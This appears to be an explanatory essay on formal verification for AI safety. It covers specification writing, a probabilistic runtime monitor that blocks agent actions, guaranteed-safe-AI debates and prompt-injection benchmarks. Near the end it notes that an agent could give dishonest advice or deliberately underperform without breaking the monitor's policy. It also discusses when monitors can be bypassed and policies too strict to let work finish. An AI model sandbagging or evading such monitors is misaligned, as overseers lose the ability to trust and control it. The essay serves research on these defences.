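Bunel and colleagues write that a verified network of this kind solves its task "with no caveats". That seems too strong, because the proof assumes noiseless measurements, a known number of non-zero entries, and a known minimum size for each. It also covers only one way of measuring, and a different one requires a new network and a new proof. Still, an engineer can list and check these assumptions. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that for most prediction tasks it is hard even to define the correct response to every input.

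### Are small image changes worth proving anything about?

Most of the guarantees in Dvijotham's work concern images within some distance of a test image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that this is a poor model of real attacks. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would need changes that a person could not detect, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop or re-film the video to get past automatic detection, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

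Distance between pixel values is also a bad measure of what people notice. Viewers barely notice when a picture moves sideways by one pixel, but for most images this is a large change by the usual mathematical measures. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but does worse on ordinary signs. Certified training does lower accuracy on ordinary images, as the CIFAR-10 results show.

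They criticize work that claims to improve security, but accept there may be other reasons to study small perturbations. Kohli and colleagues gave one in 2019, calling small image changes "an excellent testbed" for developing methods of evaluation, training and verification. They also said they had begun to explore specifications "directly relevant in the real world".

This is a reasonable defence of the methods, and the later work partly supports it, since the relaxations did carry over to pendulums and sums. However, Qin and colleagues widened only the condition on the outputs. The set of inputs was still a small box around each test example. They would have liked to cover every "reasonable" input, but they say this set is hard to define in most applications. Gilmer and colleagues object mainly to the choice of input set, so their objection also applies to the 2019 experiments. It does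 not apply to compressed sensing, because there S_in contains every signal that the task allows.

Kohli and colleagues also conceded that correct behaviour is "often difficult to precisely state". They proposed systems that start from partial human specifications and learn the rest from people's feedback on how the systems behave. A learned specification could cover things that nobody knows how to write down, but it could also be wrong, and a system proved to meet it could then still behave incorrectly.

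### The "science of specification"

In the research programme MATS publishes for him, Dvijotham writes that much alignment work evaluates and improves alignment, while "far less work" has gone into specifying the behaviour agents should align to. He gives no count to support this. He proposes adapting the formal specifications of unsafe behaviour that researchers have written for robots and computer systems, finding out what can and cannot be formally specified, and scaling up *autoformalization*, the use of AI to turn ordinary-language requirements into formal specifications.

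This part of the programme is a single paragraph and names no formalism. Robotics researchers often use temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the arm never moves while the gate is open". Operating systems enforce least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires. Both describe what a system must not do, which is usually easier to write down than everything it should do.

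*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that such rules transfer badly to AI agents. An operating system has a fixed list of actions to permit or forbid, whereas an agent combines tools, visits arbitrary web addresses and takes on new sub-goals as it works. Existing systems that translate ordinary language into formal rules typically rely on a single call to a language model, and nobody validates the result.

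Dvijotham does not say who should choose the behaviours to specify, or where he expects the limits to be. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which he co-wrote with Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and others, takes the formal policy as given and relies on a security engineer for the probability bounds.

### How reliable is autoformalization?

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write formal specifications for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The agents wrote them in Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust. Each specification defines which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. It passed only if it classified every hidden test case correctly, including inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs.

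The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.1%, while three open models passed 21.5% to 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. The models date from early 2026 or shortly after, and each had a budget of $2.50 per problem, so current models would probably do better.

Some specification errors do more harm than others. If a specification rejects correct outputs, a good program fails verification and someone investigates, but if it accepts wrong outputs, a bad program can pass. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of finding the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. A specification that omits the word "first" would allow a program that returns the position of the third occurrence. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted all the valid test cases on 76.6% of the problems, but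 on nearly one in five of all the problems, the specification accepted those cases and also an invalid input or a wrong output.

Writing a specification also seems to be a different skill from writing a program. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved, in Python, 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. When asked to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones.

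Shorter statements are easier to formalize. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a method that generates several candidate translations and selects one. With two open models, the method succeeded on 89.7% and 75.7% of assertions about code. It did worse when the assertion was misleading or incorrect, because the models tended to write something that looked valid.

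The same tendency causes more trouble when a model can see the program its specification will be used to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement together with a C program that, unknown to the models, was wrong. Across 903 such programs, each model wrote a specification classed as faithful in only about a quarter of cases. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the faulty program passed the model's specification. In 74 of these the specification was too weak to catch the fault, and in the other 111 the model had mostly described the faulty code's behaviour instead of the required behaviour. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and their automatic checks could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications, so the true success rate may be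 higher. Even so, it looks unwise to let a model read the code before it writes the specification.

Amster and colleagues apply a similar precaution to checking specifications. In their tool, one model translates the formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the two English texts. They averaged the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of unfaithful ones caught. By this measure, the tool scored 87.9% to 93.1% across four formal languages, while asking a model directly whether the requirement and specification agree scored 79.6% to 84.0%. Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer faithful specifications, though. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, the tool caught 88.4% of the unfaithful specifications, while a direct question that included the same guidance on what to look for caught 95.9%.

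All these tests use requirements with a definite meaning. Codeforces has an official verdict for every test case, but no comparable verdicts exist for "do not mislead the user". *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) is the closest test of what Dvijotham proposes for agents. Mondl and colleagues started with 88 safety rules, written in ordinary language, for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had a language model translate the document into a formal policy. They used automatic checks for syntax and contradictions, and another language model to judge the meaning. The result covered more of the rules than the hand-written code did.

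Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of the agent against the policy. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, the agent tried to write to a record in 259 runs, and the policy blocked 253 of them. They present the high blocking rate as a strength, and the agent may have broken a rule each time. The rules it triggered most often require it to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. But they measured only how much the policy enforced, and a policy that banned all writing would have blocked all 259 runs. They did not measure whether the agent could still do its job, though they warn that developers switch off policies that are too strict.

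## What can a guarantee say about a whole AI agent, and about alignment?

A policy like the one for medical records governs what an agent does, so nobody has to prove anything about the language model that chooses the actions. Dvijotham's papers from 2018 to 2024 mostly concern what a network outputs, but in June 2026 Solko-Breslin and colleagues, with Dvijotham as last author, bounded the probability that an agent's actions break a written policy. The proof doesn't depend on the model's internals, so the model can be any size.

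### Checking the action instead of the network

The method needs a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes against a formal policy before the action runs. For each command, the monitor works out what state the computer would be in afterwards and checks that state against the policy. It either lets the command run or blocks it and returns an explanation, so that the agent can try something else. Security engineers have used this design since the 1970s.

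Earlier monitors for agents work with facts that are either true or false. But whether a file contains personal data is often a classifier's guess, given as a probability, and converting it to true or false with a cut-off discards information. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to send text that depends on two messages, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of referring to a protected company. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor treats both as harmless and allows the agent to send the text. Yet the probability that at least one refers to the company is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

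### The worst case over all correlations

Solko-Breslin and colleagues write the policy in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. Their main example is an agent that removes sensitive data from file A with a redaction tool, joins the result to file B, copies the combined file and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the tool fails with probability 0.1. The rules say that sensitive data leaks if

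(A is sensitive and the tool fails) or B is sensitive.

If the three events are independent, the first part has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the whole has probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But nobody knows that they are independent. The tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that A contains, which would raise the probability of the first part to 0.1, its maximum. If the two routes to a leak also never occur together, their probabilities add up to 0.30, the most that any correlation between the events can give. A monitor that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would therefore stop this file if it used the worst case, but send it if it assumed independence.

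The difference is small here, but it can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice, assuming independence gives a failure probability of 0.01, but if the tool misses the same item both times, the true probability is still 0.1. The worst case can also overstate the risk. In the file example, the true probability could be as low as 0.20, and the monitor cannot detect this.

Finding the exact worst case requires searching every possible combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a semidefinite relaxation, which Dvijotham and his co-authors had applied to image classifiers in 2020. The relaxation tracks only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. They first rewrite the rules so that each depends on at most two facts, which turns every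 rule into a linear equation. For example, the probability that the joined file is sensitive equals the sum of the probabilities for its two parts, minus the probability that both parts are sensitive. The solver then looks for the table of pair probabilities that makes a leak most likely, considering only tables with no negative eigenvalues.

Like the relaxations of networks, this relaxation covers every possible case and some impossible ones, so its answer can be above the true worst case but never below it. In a hand calculation, the conditions listed in the paper give about 0.50 on the file example, because they allow a pair probability to be negative or to exceed the probability of one of its members. Ruling out both brings the answer back to exactly 0.30. The benchmark results are good enough to suggest that the software includes a condition of this kind.

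### What the benchmarks measured

The researchers used recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, Intercode (shell commands) and ATBench (tool use), and six tasks on leaks in cryptographic software. For the agent tasks, an action counted as a violation if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a limit of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. They defined "security" as the share of violations that were blocked and "utility" as the share of blocked actions that were violations.

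The new method scored 1.000 for security throughout. This follows from the soundness proof, because a bound that is never too low cannot miss an action whose exact worst case is over the limit. The utility score is more informative because it shows whether the relaxation is loose. It was 1.000 everywhere except on ATBench at the 0.8 limit, where it was 0.983. The method averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on the agent tasks, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for Praline, an earlier sound method, but Praline was faster on the cryptographic tasks.

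A rival that sampled facts as if they were independent blocked only 60% to 70% of the violations on Intercode. Most of that shortfall seems to have come from the sampler drawing each probability from somewhere within its permitted range, rather than from the independence assumption. When the researchers made it use the top of the range, it blocked 83% to 96%. When all the files were positively correlated, assuming independence made the sampler block too much. At the strictest limit, 39% of its blocks were unnecessary, compared with 2% for the new method.

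These results are about computing a bound. They don't measure how many leaks a monitor would prevent, or how often an agent could still finish its work, which is what people usually mean by utility. The researchers generated the probabilities for the agent tasks at random and added a final data-sharing step to every Intercode run. They left out agent tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules because they could not compute the exact answer for those.

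### What the guarantee assumes

Solko-Breslin and colleagues let the attacker influence the agent's instructions and data, and even be the user. But they assume that the attacker cannot bypass, disable or rewrite the monitor, and that the policy forbids the right things. The rules must also correctly describe what each command does to a file.

They also assume that attackers cannot change how often the tools fail. An engineer measures the failure rate on test cases and uses the upper end of a confidence interval. A tool with no failures in 100 trials, for example, gets an upper limit of about 3% at 95% confidence. That limit is unreliable if an attacker can choose inputs on which the tool fails more often. The paper justifies the assumption by saying that the tool may see only trusted inputs or may itself be robust, like a text classifier trained to withstand particular changes. It leaves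 checking either condition out of scope. Certified classifiers, which Dvijotham worked on earlier, are one way to meet the second condition, but the small perturbation radii of their certificates would then limit the agent's guarantee too.

The authors acknowledge that on long tasks, as an agent combines more files, the bound can climb to 1 even if each file carries little risk. For example, if twenty files are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the worst case is that no two are ever sensitive together, so the probabilities add up to 1. (If the files were independent, the probability that at least one is sensitive would be 0.64.) Knowing how the facts are correlated can lower the bound, but somebody has to supply that knowledge. When the calculation becomes too slow, the monitor could ask the user to decide, though the authors warn that people tire of approving requests.

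Real agents also write scripts as they go, and the authors say nobody can model these in advance. Even for the Intercode runs, which are among the simplest available, they had to model some commands by hand. The need to model programs in advance looks like the most serious practical limit, because coding agents spend much of their time writing and running new ones.

### The larger ambition

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a similar structure for a much larger purpose. Powerful AI would act only through a verifier, which checks its outputs against a safety specification. The specification refers to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, they point out, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, whereas safety usually depends on outcomes. Dvijotham's proofs about image classifiers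 relate inputs to outputs. The agent paper goes a little further because its rules describe what happens to files, but its world model consists of only five kinds of effect a command can have on a file's sensitivity.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. On their scale for verifiers, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9 out of 10, and the agent paper's bound would qualify if its inputs are correct. The paper's policy would be at about level 3 of 7 for specifications, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties. The highest level is a specification of everything humans might want in every context.

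Their applications range from translating computer code to diagnosing disease and stabilising the climate. They accept that a world model will contain errors, and show how to account for these errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The bound weakens as plans get longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over a thousand steps.

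Dvijotham is not among the paper's 17 authors and appears to have taken no public position on guaranteed safe AI. The paper's main text cites him once, for a 2010 paper with Emanuel Todorov, among works showing that data usually cannot identify a person's reward function uniquely.

### The critics and the replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He adds that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real system. He also objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches a partly unknown reality. His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans,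 which he thinks would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says it cannot replace work on AI safety, because machine learning will remain better at some tasks and a trivial loop turns a tool into an agent.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* emphasizes the gap between software and the physical world. Dickson notes that engineers verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best, doubts that AI will help with modelling before it is itself dangerous, and asks how anyone could know that a given machine is the one described in the proof.

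*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers both. Ammann, who co-wrote the original paper, largely agrees that the weights of large models are intractable, but replies that the guarantees concern the world model instead. A world model can also be accurate without being exact. For instance, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. For short horizons, Ammann suggests verifying only that a cautious backup controller could still recover the system from whatever state the AI puts it in next. Cryptographic checks on the hardware could tie a proof to a particular machine.

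The disagreement about DNA remains unsettled, partly because the proponents don't all propose the same thing. In the comments under Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, another author of the 2024 paper, says that he and Max Tegmark never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. They assumed that a safety board would approve a list of sequences and that a machine would provably make nothing else. That proposal is far more plausible, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that verifies whether a given sequence's risk stays below a limit, and Ammann defends a version of that.

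Ammann also concedes that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but not chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complained in the same comment thread that advocates point to closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important. He has a point, although a method that secured only critical infrastructure would still be valuable.

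### Which criticisms reach Dvijotham's work?

Both critics are addressing the larger ambition. The complaint about size applies to Dvijotham's work on networks, where the bounds loosened on bigger classifiers, but not to the agent paper, which doesn't try to verify the network. The complaint that verified software cannot replace safety research doesn't apply to his work at all, because his monitor is placed around a general-purpose agent and doesn't replace it.

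The objection about world models applies in part to Dvijotham's work. People designed the copy command, so they can say exactly what it does, which they can't do for a virus. A rule about copying files is therefore much more reliable than a model of the human body. But what counts as "sensitive" depends on what people would mind disclosing, not on the file system, and the agent paper relies on a fallible classifier to identify it. Dickson's point about short periods applies fully, since the paper found that its bound becomes useless on long runs.

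### What cheaper proofs change

In 2019 Kohli and colleagues hoped that AI would help evaluation and verification keep up with AI. This is now happening for ordinary software. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit the job because a small, trusted program checks every proof. If a model writes nonsense, the program rejects it and the model has to try again. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI produced verified code for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team is applying the method to Signal, aiming to make it the first formally verified messaging app.

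All of this applies to code written by people or AI, not to behaviour that a network learned. A program usually has parts with separate purposes, which can be verified one at a time, but a trained network has millions of weights and no such design. AI can help to build better network verifiers, as Vibecheck's success in the 2026 competition showed, but making proofs easier to write does not tighten a loose bound or determine what should be proved. Tegmark proposes extracting what a network has learned and turning it into verified code, and he conjectures that this will get easier as networks become more intelligent. If extraction fails for the most useful abilities, Hatfield-Dodds's objection about competitiveness still applies.

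Proofs that are easier to produce could still help the agent paper's approach a lot, because a monitor is ordinary software. AI could help prove that the monitor's code checks every action. It might also help with scripts, if agents had to supply a machine-checked proof of what each new script does to the files it touches. For future work, Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose the less strict approach of modeling scripts automatically as agents write them and including any uncertainty in the bound. Neither approach would show that the policy is right or that a learned detector fails as rarely as its tests suggest.

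### Alignment and security testing

A monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider agents that make mistakes or that attackers have misled, but the same bound would cover an agent with harmful aims, provided that the agent could not influence the tools' failure rates either. In this respect the work resembles AI control, the study of how to use AI safely without trusting it. But the guarantee is not evidence that the agent is aligned, because an agent could give dishonest advice or deliberately do its task badly without making any tool call that the policy forbids.

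Dvijotham has said little directly about alignment, except to remark in his MATS programme that researchers neglect specification. He has not claimed in his published work on verification that provable defences would make an AI system aligned, and he has not said how much of the alignment problem formal specifications could cover. His MATS profile also lists dangerous capability evaluations, red-teaming and scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check), none of which requires proofs.

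The first project in that programme is security testing. He writes that existing benchmarks for agents contain bugs and use unrealistic tasks, attacks and assumptions about the attacker, and he invites fellows to fix them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), a ServiceNow paper that he jointly supervised, had already found that a simple filter between an agent and its tools stopped nearly all the attacks in several public benchmarks. It concluded that the benchmarks were too easy and called for stronger attacks. He and his colleagues had given the same warning about weak adversaries for image classifiers in 2019.

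Other specialists also want both. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work. They ranked formal verification of security properties ninth for importance and standards for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. The two kinds of work are hard to separate in the agent paper, because the bound on each tool's failure rate comes from testing. If the tests are too easy, the bound will be wrong, and the monitor's guarantee will be unreliable even if it is calculated correctly.
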